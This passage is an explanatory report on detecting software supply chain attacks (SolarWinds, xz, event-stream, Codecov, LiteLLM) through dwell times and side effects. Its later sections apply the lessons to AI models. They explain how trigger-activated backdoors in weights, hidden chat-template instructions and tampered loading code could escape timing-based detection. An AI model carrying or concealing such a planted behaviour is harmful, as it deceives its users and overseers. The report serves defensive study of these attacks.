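# How software supply chain compromises were detected, and what could reveal a compromised AI model

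## Four software compromises and how long each went unnoticed

In a supply chain compromise, an attacker tampers with a product at its maker or distributor. Users then install the altered version themselves, usually as an ordinary update from a supplier they have good reason to trust. Software is well suited to this kind of attack. A program that updates itself fetches whatever its maker publishes, and a package manager, the tool programmers use to download components that other people wrote, also fetches everything those components depend on. One break-in at a maker can therefore reach thousands of organisations.

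It also puts the altered file on thousands of machines, and any of their owners might notice something odd. In four well-documented cases between 2018 and 2024, the altered software circulated for between about five weeks and nearly ten months before anyone understood what it was. These cases are also relevant to AI models, because people now download them in much the same way, as files from public sites, and an attacker could tamper with those files too.

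### What the attackers altered

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The attackers tampered with the build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product, and left alone the source code repository, where programmers store their code. *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, describes the tool they planted on the server. Once a second, the tool checked for a running build of Orion. When it found one, it replaced a single source file with a malicious version, waited for the build to end and restored the original. Before the swap it compared hashes, which are short values computed from a file that change if the file changes, because a failed build would have led SolarWinds' developers to look for the cause. Customers received a digitally signed file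 containing almost 4,000 lines of backdoor code, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*. A backdoor is a hidden function that an attacker can use, in this case to enter the customer's network from outside. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100.

The xz utils are free file-compression tools included in many Linux systems. Someone using the account of one of the project's developers put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Andres Freund, the developer who found it, explained how it worked in a message to a security mailing list, which Patrakov (2024) reposted in full in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Most of the harmful code was disguised as compressed test files in the public repository. The line that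 unpacked and activated it was present only in the release archives from which Linux distributions, the organisations that ship complete Linux systems, build their packages. The backdoor then changed how the ssh server, which accepts remote logins, checked a login key. Freund had not worked out exactly what it let through, but thought it probably gave some form of access without a valid login. Few distributions had adopted the two versions by then, and most of those used them in pre-release editions.

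A JavaScript component called event-stream had a single owner who had largely stopped working on it. In the late summer of 2018 a user named right9ctrl offered to help, and the owner gave him the right to publish new versions. He made event-stream depend on a small new component, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at first. The dependency also allowed later compatible versions, and on 5 October 2018 version 0.1.1 of flatmap-stream was published with malicious code in it. From that day anyone who installed event-stream 3.3.6 also got the malicious code, although event-stream itself had not changed. Grander and Tal count 8 million downloads and 3,931 other packages that used event-stream in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*. Few of those users were targets, because the code was written to attack Copay, a bitcoin wallet. Its last stage took the private keys of wallets that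 held more than 100 bitcoins or 1,000 units of Bitcoin Cash, a related currency.

Codecov sells a service that measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Its customers' build servers used to download a script called the Bash Uploader and run it immediately. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found the key to the script's storage in a public copy of another Codecov product and added one line to the script. The line sent the attacker the address of the customer's code repository and all the environment variables from every server that ran the script. Environment variables are named settings in which build servers often hold passwords and access keys. Three other Codecov tools used the same script, so their users received the line too.

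In each case the attackers altered the product as delivered, and the place where a careful person might have checked the code was clean, or nearly so. SolarWinds' repository never contained the backdoor. A reader of the xz repository could have found some odd test files, but not the line that activated them. Right9ctrl published event-stream 4.0.0, which no longer used flatmap-stream, on 16 September, almost three weeks before the malicious version of flatmap-stream existed. The newest event-stream code was therefore clean throughout. The hash that Codecov displayed on GitHub, where it published its code, still matched the unaltered script.

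### Dwell time and its five dates

Dwell time is the time from the first malicious release to its recognition as malicious. People also use the term, or quote figures that look like it, for longer and shorter stretches, so it helps to fix five dates for each case:

- access, when the attacker gains the ability to alter the product;
- first malicious release, when users can first get the altered version;
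- first signal, the earliest observation, by anyone, of something the compromise caused;
- recognition, the moment someone understands that a signal comes from deliberate tampering;
- public disclosure, when the users at large can find out.

Each interval starts when the compromised software is released, rather than when the attacker gains access, because users can't notice anything before the release. It ends when someone recognizes the tampering, because any later delay depends on how fast people warn each other rather than on how hard the tampering was to see.

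| | SolarWinds Orion | xz utils | event-stream | Codecov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | January 2019 or earlier | no break-in known; a developer's account | between 5 August and 4 September 2018 | 31 January 2021 |
| First malicious release | build 20 February 2020, release March 2020 | about 24 February 2024 | 5 October 2018 | 31 January 2021 |
| First signal | May 2020 (alleged) | before version 5.6.1 | 29 October 2018 | 1 April 2021 |
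| Recognition | by 12 December 2020 | by 29 March 2024 | 20 November 2018 | 1 April 2021 |
| Public disclosure | 13 December 2020 | 29 March 2024 | 26 November 2018 | 15 April 2021 |
| Access to recognition | about 700 days or more | no starting date | 77 to 107 days | 60 days |
| Dwell time | 296 days from the build | 34 days | 46 days | 60 days |
| First release to first signal | 71 to 101 days from the build | under 34 days | 24 days | 60 days |
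| First signal to recognition | 195 to 225 days | some weeks | 22 days | none |
| Recognition to disclosure | 1 day | very short | 6 days | 14 days |

The SolarWinds column needs the most care because its access date has already been revised once. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, places the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. Cybersecurity Dive gives the day as 4 September, with a first test by the attackers on 12 September. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, 465 days after 4 September 2019, but that figure is out of date. About five months after the discovery, SolarWinds reported that the attackers had used stolen credentials inside its systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019. That puts access in January 2019 at the latest, roughly 23 months before anyone recognised the attack.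 The company still did not know precisely when or how the attackers first got in, so access may have begun earlier.

Neither figure is a dwell time, because customers had nothing harmful to notice for most of those months. The malicious code entered Orion on 20 February 2020, and CrowdStrike found the same date stamped in the planted tool. From then to 12 December is 296 days. But that was a build date, and SolarWinds shipped the affected builds to customers between March and June. Counted from release, the dwell time is 256 to 286 days, depending on the day in March. Customers had already received a tampered product in the October 2019 release, which contained the attackers' test changes. According to Microsoft, these were empty classes, program structures with nothing in them. Counting from that release would put the dwell time above 400 days, but an empty class does nothing and gives users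 very little to detect, so February is the better starting point.

The end of the SolarWinds interval is also uncertain. FireEye, a security firm and SolarWinds customer, noticed an intrusion into its own network in November 2020 and traced it to Orion, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), a summary by the audit office of the US Congress. FireEye must have understood what it had found some time before it told SolarWinds on 12 December, so 296 days may be some days too long. The public heard almost immediately, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies on 13 December and SolarWinds made its own announcement on the 14th, according to NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures*.

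For xz, the 34 days run from the release of version 5.6.0, about 24 February 2024, to Freund's public message of 29 March. He had already written to Debian's security team and to a mailing list for distributions, so 34 days is an upper limit. It is hard to date when the attacker gained access, because nobody appears to have broken in. The changes came from an account that had the right to make them. Freund thought the account's owner was more likely to be involved than to have had the account stolen, because the owner had written to several mailing lists about supposed fixes for problems the backdoor was causing.

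The event-stream dates are nearly all public because people discovered the compromise through open bug reports. Only the disclosure date requires judgement. On 20 November 2018 a user called FallingSnow suspected an injection attack and opened a public bug report against event-stream. But flatmap-stream remained available until 26 November, when the story reached the wider programming community and npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, removed it. For the great majority of users, the 26th was the first day they could have known.

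Codecov's interval is the clearest of the four because, as far as Codecov could establish, the attacker gained access on the day of the first alteration. Sixty days later, on 1 April 2021, a customer compared the hash of the downloaded script with the published one and reported the mismatch to Codecov, which repaired the script that day. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* gives the same dates. Codecov did not email its customers until 15 April, and before then those whose keys the attacker had copied had no particular reason to change them. Those two weeks do not count towards the dwell time, but they were the longest such delay in the four cases, and customers bore the risk.

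### The window of opportunity

The window of opportunity, the period in which the malicious version could be downloaded, is easy to confuse with dwell time. The window indicates how many people an attacker can reach, whereas dwell time is how long the altered version escapes notice. The two differed greatly in the SolarWinds case. In June 2020 the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment, and later builds were clean. But Orion servers that had already taken the update kept running the backdoor until their owners installed a newer version. So for the last 165 to 194 days of the 296-day dwell time, more than half of it, the machines on which SolarWinds built Orion no longer contained the attackers' code. An inspection of the build process in September, for example, could have found only traces. The backdoor itself could be found only in the altered files that customers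 had.

The attacker repeatedly switched Codecov's script between the original and an altered version. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) counts 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April in which the altered version was up. Two customers who fetched the script on the same day could therefore have received different files, and a customer who compared hashes between those periods would have found a match. Codecov does not give the total length of the periods, so it is unclear for how much of the 60 days a download was dangerous.

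The event-stream window outlasted the dwell time. It was open for 52 days, including six after FallingSnow publicly identified the problem. The harm did not end when the window closed, because Copay's developers had built the malicious code into versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 of their wallet, and npm could not remove those copies from users' phones and computers. The developers told users to treat their private keys as stolen, install version 5.2.0 and move all their money to a new wallet.

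The number of downloads in a window is a poor guide to the number of victims, and press reports on SolarWinds repeatedly confused the two. The figure of 18,000 came from the company's download records. SolarWinds says it includes customers who never installed the update and others who installed it on a server without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. The estimate of fewer than 100 victims comes from a sample of network records, which indicated that very few of the online servers ever exchanged anything with the attackers' own server. This is a statistical estimate by the company whose product was at fault, though SolarWinds says it agrees with those of US government bodies and outside researchers. The low number made detection harder, because thousands of organisations had the altered file but only a small fraction had an intruder whose activity might reveal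 it.

### From the first signal to recognition

Dwell time consists of the wait until someone observes anything and the wait until someone understands the observation, and the two call for different remedies. All of Codecov's 60 days fell in the first wait. Once a customer checked the file against its published hash, there was no second wait, because a mismatch more or less shows that the file is not the one the maker meant to supply.

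The event-stream compromise went undetected for 46 days. Nobody reported anything for the first 24. On 29 October 2018, a programmer named Jayden Seric reported an unexpected warning about an outdated encryption function to nodemon, a popular tool that had event-stream among its dependencies. The warning looked like a routine maintenance problem in nodemon, and another 22 days passed before FallingSnow traced it to code that should not have been there. Grander and Tal think the package would probably have gone undetected for a long time without that warning. Their timeline offers some support for this, since it includes no other signal from the first three and a half weeks.

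The xz backdoor showed signs of trouble quickly, though the earliest cannot be dated exactly. Soon after 5.6.0, it caused crashes and memory errors in some configurations, which the attacker tried to fix in 5.6.1. Freund had seen odd symptoms over several weeks, including logins that used too much processing power, before he worked out the cause. Those weeks made up much of the backdoor's short dwell time.

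At SolarWinds, the second wait was longer than the whole dwell time in any of the other three cases. The earliest recorded signal dates from May 2020, when a government agency allegedly told SolarWinds that its software might be compromised and the company allegedly failed to find the cause. ProgramBusiness' *SEC Sues SolarWinds Over 2020 Hack Attributed to Russians* attributes this allegation to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued SolarWinds and its security chief for fraud in October 2023. NYU's *Defendant Name*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, lists the case's first resolution under 20 November 2025.

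Evidence from outside the lawsuit also supports this. The same attackers entered a think tank's network through Orion in June and July 2020. SecurityWeek quotes Volexity, the security firm helping the think tank, as having concluded at the time that the SolarWinds server was the likely source, though it did not fully understand how the breach had happened. SolarWinds also reviewed old support cases and found two that it believes may have been related. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies, and none of them found the malicious code. The other came in November 2020, weeks before the compromise was discovered.

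Counting from the SEC's date, the lag from first signal to recognition was 195 to 225 days, or two thirds to three quarters of the 296 days. If the SEC's allegation is set aside and the count starts from Volexity's work, the lag was still four and a half to six and a half months. Either way, several capable people correctly suspected the product but could not confirm it. The missing step was to ask whether the intruder had come in through the maker's own signed update, which was much less obvious at the time than a stolen password or an unknown flaw.

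People identified every first signal in the table afterwards, by searching records once they knew about the compromise. SolarWinds searched its support cases this way because investigators, regulators and Congress wanted answers. Nobody has published a comparable search of the logs of Codecov's customers, so "none" in the first-signal column means that no earlier observation has come to light. A build server may well have logged a connection to a strange address in February 2021 without anyone reading the log.

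### What there is to tamper with in a model

A model artifact is the full set of files distributed under an AI model's name. Many people download models from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that does for models roughly what npm does for JavaScript packages. An attacker who compromised the model's maker, or the hub account that publishes the model, could alter the artifact in several places.

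The largest files contain the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. A large language model has billions of them, and a person can't learn anything by reading them. A configuration file records the model's size and layout so that other software can put it together. The tokenizer cuts text into short pieces and gives each a number, since the model works only on numbers. The chat template combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the one long text that the model receives. An attacker who altered the template could add an instruction that the user never sees. Loading code runs when someone opens a model file or starts the model. Not every model comes with its own loading code, but some file formats for weights can also contain code.

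Tampered loading code is ordinary malicious software. It runs with the permissions of the person who started it and can read passwords and send them away, as Codecov's extra line did. Tampered weights are numbers on which a separate program does arithmetic, so they cannot open a connection or start a process by themselves. They can only change the model's answers, which can affect what people or programs do based on them.

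A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that somebody has planted in its weights or other files, and a trigger is the input that switches it on. If a company uses a backdoored model to write code, the model might write sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, then leave a security hole that the attacker knows how to use. The phrase is the trigger, and it could be something an ordinary user types without thinking, such as the name of a particular company or product.

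Conditions like this are older than AI models. The malicious part of flatmap-stream was encrypted, and the key was the one-line description of the Copay project, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet". In any other project the code failed to decrypt and did nothing. A GitHub user called maths22 found the key by trying the descriptions of one package after another until the code decrypted. This was possible because maths22 had the encrypted block and could tell immediately when a key was right. Someone who suspects a model has no such block to test. The planted behaviour is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else the model can do, and a wrong guess at the trigger produces an ordinary answer, just as it would in an uncompromised model. If the attacker has done the work well, there may be no sign of the compromise until someone enters the trigger.

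## Unexplained slowness, crashes and warnings

The xz and event-stream compromises were discovered because a program misbehaved slightly and a programmer investigated. This way of detecting compromises relies on side effects of the attacker's code on the machine of someone who isn't looking for an attack. The code might use processor time or memory, clash with another program, or call a function that prints a warning. Attackers don't intend these effects and usually remove any they discover. Someone who runs a program often and knows how it normally behaves can notice the effects without a security team.

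LiteLLM, a Python component that attackers compromised in March 2026, is a third example and by far the fastest.

### Half a second in xz

Andres Freund wrote in his message that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, someone who works out what a program does from its compiled form. He was using the development version of Debian, a Linux distribution. He had noticed ssh logins using too much processor time and error reports from valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors. Both symptoms involved liblzma, the part of xz that other programs load to compress and decompress data.

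In the message that Patrakov reposted, Freund tried to log in to his own machine under a user name that did not exist and timed the refusal. It took 0.299 seconds with a clean liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one, so the attacker's code added about half a second even to failed logins, which were of no use to the attacker. The timing command showed 0.202 seconds of processor time for both runs because it counted only the program that requested the login, and the extra work happened in the server.

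Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH, the server that controls remote logins, so that it can report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on many Linux systems. The systemd library depends on liblzma, a compression library, so the modified server loaded liblzma even though OpenSSH doesn't use it directly.

When Freund started the server by hand, the slowdown disappeared. He worked out that the code stayed quiet unless several conditions held:

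- the program had to run under the name /usr/sbin/sshd;
- the setting TERM, which describes the user's terminal, had to be absent;
- the setting LANG, which gives the system's language, had to be present;
- two settings that programmers use to examine how a program loads its libraries, LD_DEBUG and LD_PROFILE, had to be absent.

The code also seemed to detect some debuggers, tools that run a program step by step. Together, the conditions fit a server that the system started by itself and exclude most of the ways a person would start one by hand. The script that inserted the backdoor acted only on 64-bit x86 Linux, with particular build tools, when a Debian or RPM package (the two main package formats) was being built. Freund thought the attacker had probably added the package condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

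Once he knew the conditions, though, he could switch the backdoor on and off. Asking the server to print its help text took about 0.5 seconds on his older machine when the conditions held, and about 0.01 seconds when he set TERM. He used a tracing feature of Intel processors to see where the slow and fast runs diverged, then stopped the program just before that point with a debugger. The slow step was a search through the symbol tables, the lists of function names and addresses that a program keeps in memory. The backdoor needed the address of the function that checks login keys so that it could replace that function with its own code.

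The memory errors and crashes had a separate cause. The hidden code assumed that data was arranged in memory in a particular way, and it failed when the arrangement differed. The attacker tried to fix this in version 5.6.1 by making three changes to the public repository and then adjusting the hidden code to match. The new version also removed function names from the backdoor, which made it harder to read. So the attacker was reading the error reports as well, and had time to act on them. If the first version had caused only memory errors and no delay, the repairs might have worked.

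Even after Freund found the cause, he at first thought someone had tampered with Debian's own package, and he reported it to Debian. He then found the same code in the release archives that the xz project published.

### A warning in event-stream

In October 2018, Jayden Seric filed a bug report about nodemon, a tool that restarts a program whenever its files change. He was running the latest versions of nodemon and Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Node.js 11.0.0 printed a warning that crypto.createDecipher, a function for decrypting data, was deprecated, meaning that the Node.js developers advised against using it.

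Under his report, *Deprecation warning at start*, another user posted a stack trace, the list of calls that had led to the warning. It led from event-stream to character 1,264 of line 1 of index.min.js, a file in flatmap-stream. The line was that long because the file was minified, meaning a tool had removed comments and spaces and shortened names to make it smaller. People rarely read such files, and malicious code added to one doesn't look much stranger than the rest. FallingSnow later told a commenter that he had just followed the stack traces until he reached very strange code that looked like a deliberately disguised payload.

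The warning appeared on machines that had nothing to do with Copay, because the code tested for Copay by attempting the decryption and so called the outdated function in any project that had a description. npm's security team wrote in *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) that the payload had no effect in any other environment, which is true of the theft but not of the warning. The attacker had written the code so that any error would pass silently, but a deprecation warning is not an error, so Node.js printed it. The recommended function, createDecipheriv, has a name two letters longer, and one commenter thought that with those two letters the package might have gone unnoticed for years.

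Standard automatic checks would probably have missed the malicious code. Static analysis examines code without running it. The attacker had written revealing words, including the names of the decryption functions, in hexadecimal and had encrypted the later stages, so a static analysis tool would have found mostly meaningless text. People also tend to run these tools on the code in the public repository, but the malicious code was only in the npm package. Dynamic analysis runs the code and monitors its behavior, but only under the conditions the tester tries. The theft code needed a release build of Copay and then a user on the live Bitcoin network. Dynamic analysis also slows programs down, so few people run it on systems in daily use, where those conditions might have arisen.

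This reasoning is convincing for the later stages but seems a little too pessimistic about the first. That stage ran widely and behaved oddly for a component that transforms data streams, opening a file disguised as test data and calling a decryption function. A tool that restricted each component to the operations it needs would likely have blocked the file access, but nobody had one in place, so only the warning was left to reveal the attack.

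### Eleven thousand processes in LiteLLM

Programs use LiteLLM to reach AI models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers with a stolen publishing key uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both searched the machine they were installed on for passwords, access keys and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers.

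Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, even in a program that never uses LiteLLM. The first public report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, describes a bug in the malware. The file launched a second copy of Python to do the stealing. That copy ran the same file as it started and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory.

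The machine belonged to its engineer Callum McMahon. The official advisory, reprinted in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), credits him with the discovery. A plugin in his code editor depended on LiteLLM and fetched the new version at 10:58, six minutes after its release. By 11:09 about 11,000 processes had slowed his laptop to a crawl, and he forced it to shut down. The shutdown interrupted the malware while it was writing a file meant to keep it on the machine permanently, and left that file empty.

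FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the conversation in which McMahon looked for the cause with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The assistant's first diagnosis was wrong. It said the scrambled commands he had seen were a normal way for programming tools to pass code around, found no sign of malice, and suggested that a copy of Claude Code had got stuck in a loop. It later blamed an automatic update of the editor. McMahon kept asking, and typed in the first characters of the scrambled text from a phone photo of the process list, which he had taken before the shutdown. The assistant searched the installed software for that text, found the malicious file, and at 11:40 identified a supply chain attack. McMahon then downloaded a fresh copy into an isolated environment, found the same file and wrote to PyPI.

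Published accounts disagree about when PyPI quarantined the two versions, which blocked further downloads. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) says this happened at 11:25, after the versions had been available for 46 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes. Both must be wrong, because McMahon could still download the malicious version at 11:58. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48 and the quarantine at 13:38.

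PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best evidence, since PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. It gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Counting from 10:39 puts the quarantine at 13:11 and the first report at 11:58, the same minute as McMahon's email, which suggests that 10:39 is the right starting point. The dwell time was then 61 minutes, until McMahon recognized the compromise at 11:40, and the window of opportunity stayed open for another hour and a half. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

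An automated system may have detected the compromise earlier. OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, includes an automated analysis project's verdict on version 1.82.8, time-stamped 11:15. If the analysis ran then, it was 25 minutes ahead of McMahon. But the verdict did not reach the database until 26 March, and PyPI had no report before 11:58, so it doesn't seem to have protected anyone.

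McMahon was not the only person affected. Trend Micro describes production systems failing the same day, with processors at full load and the operating system killing programs that had run out of memory. Someone else would probably have traced the problem within hours if McMahon had not. Version 1.82.7, by contrast, lacked the automatic file and ran its payload only when someone used LiteLLM's proxy server. On the forum Hacker News, *Tell HN* reported a block of encoded text in the proxy server's code, but by then version 1.82.8 was already crashing machines, so it is unclear how long 1.82.7 would have gone undetected on its own.

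A second attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 used a few lines of extra code to avoid the bug that had exposed the March attack. The malicious version, 1.107.0, again ran every time Python started, but it used a setting to stop itself from running twice and left a marker file so that it would not collect the same data again, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). Security companies still spotted it within six minutes of release by examining the package itself, as TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports. The version stayed on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

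### What had to happen each time

For each of the three discoveries, the attacker's code had to run on the finder's machine, someone had to measure the program or read its warnings, and someone had to trace the cause.

| | xz utils | event-stream | LiteLLM, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code did | searched symbol tables whenever the ssh server started | tried to decrypt its next stage | launched another copy of Python at every start of Python |
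| Side effect | half a second per login; memory errors | one line of warning | about 11,000 processes and a forced shutdown |
| Who noticed | Freund | Seric | McMahon |
| How the cause emerged | comparison of runs with the backdoor on and off | FallingSnow followed the stack trace | search for text photographed from the screen |
| Side effect to recognition | some weeks | 22 days | about half an hour |

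The bottom row roughly follows how disruptive the side effect was. People want an explanation for a crashed laptop that same morning, whereas they can live with a warning for weeks. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the order is what one would expect.

SolarWinds investigated a support case that may have been related to its compromise. The customer had noticed trouble, but nobody traced it to the malicious code. In the Codecov compromise, the added line only sent off some text, which takes very little time, and no one is known to have noticed a slowdown or a warning.

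Freund, Seric and McMahon also knew how the software normally behaved. Freund knew that a refused login should take 0.3 seconds, and Seric saw no warning when he ran the same program without nodemon. Knowing what is normal matters a great deal for detecting a compromised model.

### Altered weights take the same time to run

An attacker who changes only the values of a model's weights causes almost no slowness, crashes or warnings that could reveal the change. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the software turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same kind of calculation. The amount of work depends on how many weights there are and how they are arranged, not on their values.

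Suppose a tiny layer turns three numbers into two. It has six weights, three for each output, and its inputs are 2, 1 and 3. An attacker changes one weight from −0.5 to 0.5.

| | Weights for output A | Weights for output B | Output A | Output B | Multiplications | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, −1, 0.2 | 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Altered | 0.5, −1, 0.2 | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 6 | 4 |

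Output B is now seven times larger, which could be enough to change the model's next word, but the computer did exactly as much arithmetic as before. In general, a layer with m inputs and n outputs needs m × n multiplications and (m − 1) × n additions, whatever the values of its weights.

The same holds for a full-sized model. If it has 8 billion weights and uses each of them once per token, it does roughly 16 billion operations per token, about half of them multiplications and half additions. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. An attacker could retrain the model, change every weight and save it in the same format without changing either figure. Some of the work also grows with the length of the text, because each new token has to be related to the earlier ones, but that work depends on the length and on the model's layout, which the attacker hasn't changed.

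Software backdoors run extra code. Event-stream's malicious code, for example, had to check whether it was in the right place, and that check printed the warning. A model with a planted behaviour recognises the trigger through the same multiplications it performs for every other input, so there is no extra step to slow it down, even when the trigger appears. Timing the model on ordinary questions, or even on the trigger itself, would therefore show no difference per token.

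A clumsy edit could still make the numbers inside the model grow too large for their format, so that the model crashes or produces gibberish. One common two-byte format can't hold numbers above 65,504. Such a fault would be the nearest equivalent of the memory errors in xz, but the attacker can find it by running the model before releasing it, without having to guess how thousands of different machines will behave. An edit could also accidentally produce extremely small numbers, which slow down some processors.

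A more interesting exception is speculative decoding, which some operators use to save time. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. If an attacker alters only the large model, it may reject more of the drafted tokens when the backdoor is active, which would slow the answer. In principle this slowdown could reveal the backdoor, but it would appear only on answers in which the planted behaviour changes much of the text, and unusual questions cause the same kind of slowdown without any backdoor.

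### Loading code, added layers and longer answers

Researchers have already found malicious code inside model files on public hubs. A user may notice tampered loading code, as happened with LiteLLM's malware, if it exhausts the machine's memory or calls an outdated function. A modest delay would be much harder to spot than the one in xz, where the backdoor made a refused login take 2.7 times as long. Reading a 16-gigabyte model from a disk that delivers 2 gigabytes per second takes eight seconds. Another half second adds about 6 percent, which may be less than the variation caused by other programs using the disk. Loading also happens only once per start, perhaps once a week on a server, so users have fewer occasions to be annoyed by the delay.

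An attacker might instead add parts to the model, such as an extra layer trained to produce the planted behaviour or a small network that detects the trigger. Both add computation. Suppose the model above has 32 layers of equal size, produces a token every 20 milliseconds, and takes time in proportion to the number of operations.

| | Weights | Operations per token | Memory | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
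| Original model | 8,000,000,000 | 16.0 billion | 16.0 GB | 20.0 ms |
| Values altered | 8,000,000,000 | 16.0 billion | 16.0 GB | 20.0 ms |
| One layer added | 8,250,000,000 | 16.5 billion | 16.5 GB | 20.6 ms |
| Small trigger detector added | 8,000,524,288 | 16.001 billion | 16.001 GB | 20.001 ms |

The detector in the last row uses 2 × 4,096 × 64 weights to compress a list of 4,096 numbers to 64 and expand it again. No user would notice the thousandth of a millisecond this adds. An operator that runs the model on thousands of processors and watches costs closely might well notice the 3 percent slowdown from an added layer, and such operators probably measure speed more carefully than anyone measured ssh logins. But they would need an earlier, clean version of the same model for comparison. If the attacker tampered with the model before its first release, or if the user has only just downloaded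 it, 20.6 milliseconds would seem like the model's normal speed. The added layer also has to appear in the configuration file, where anyone who knows how many layers the model should have can see it without timing anything.

Hidden instructions in a tampered chat template take the model extra time to read, and they raise the token count that many programs display for each request. Someone who sends a ten-word question and sees a count of 200 tokens might suspect tampering, although standing instructions added by the application also raise the count. A template can also contain conditions, so an attacker could add the hidden text only when a certain word appears, and the count on every other request would be normal.

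Finally, an altered model can produce longer answers, which take more time even if the time per token is unchanged. If a planted behaviour adds a paragraph of advertising and lengthens an answer from 200 tokens to 300, the wait at 20 milliseconds per token rises from four seconds to six. A behaviour meant to waste the operator's money could make the model keep writing until it reaches its length limit, which would quickly show up in the bills. For most purposes the attacker doesn't need extra length. Code with a security hole can be as long as the safe version, or shorter, since the hole is often a missing check.

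Even a user who measured a slowdown would have trouble tracing its cause. Freund's tools led him to the exact step that took too long, and the stack trace in event-stream gave a file, a line and a character. In a language model, the same tools show a long series of matrix multiplications, whether or not the model has been compromised. They can show which layer takes the most time, but not whether anyone changed any of its millions of weights, or which ones.

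## Unusual connections and account activity

Attackers altered Orion, SolarWinds' network monitoring program. The compromise was discovered through telemetry, the records that systems keep of their own activity, such as connections, logins and processes. Users did not find it through any slowdown in their machines. Large organisations collect enormous amounts of telemetry, so security teams use programs that raise an alert when an entry looks unusual. A person then has to decide whether the alert points to a real problem.

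Telemetry can expose a supply chain compromise in two ways. It can show the altered product communicating with the attacker, for example when a server contacts an address it has no reason to contact. It can also show the attacker using the access that the product provided to log in to accounts, copy mail or start programs on other machines. A strange connection from a product leads investigators to suspect that product, but a strange login suggests a stolen password, and they may have to work back through several machines to find the product that let the attacker in.

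The attackers' later activity left records only at the few customers whose networks they chose to enter, including FireEye, the firm that uncovered the compromise.

### What Orion's backdoor did to stay out of the records

FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that the backdoor compared the date on its own file with the current time and did nothing until 12 to 14 days had passed. It picked the exact threshold at random. An administrator who installed the update on a test machine and watched its connections for a week would therefore have seen nothing wrong. The delay also meant that few people would link a new connection to an update they had installed two weeks before.

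After the wait, the backdoor checked the running programs, services and drivers for security and analysis tools. If it found certain ones, it stopped and tried again later, and it switched off some security services. It tried to reach the attackers only after these checks passed, starting with a DNS query, the request a computer sends to find the numerical address behind a name. The name was under avsvmcloud, a domain the attackers controlled, and part of it was an encoded identifier of the victim. Some of the attackers' replies shut the backdoor down permanently, while another kind directed it to a second domain, from which it took commands.

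The command traffic imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a data exchange in the genuine product. The attackers' replies looked like ordinary program data, with the commands spread over strings that resembled identification numbers. The backdoor waited for irregular periods between queries, from a minute to nine hours, so a search for connections at regular intervals would have found little.

Some security tools treat newly registered domains as suspicious, but several of the attackers' domains had first been registered years earlier. The security firm Volexity thought the attackers had bought these domains at auction or registered them after the previous owners let them lapse. Some customers may also have had incomplete records of what Orion did on the server itself. According to Securonix's *Detecting SolarWinds / SUNBURST / ECLIPSER Supply Chain Attacks*, SolarWinds had advised customers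 to exclude its components from antivirus monitoring because it could cause problems with the program.

Even so, the backdoor had to make DNS queries, which left traces. When Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later searched its logs for the avsvmcloud domain, it found requests from April 2020 onwards, peaking in July.

### Three signals that people explained in other ways

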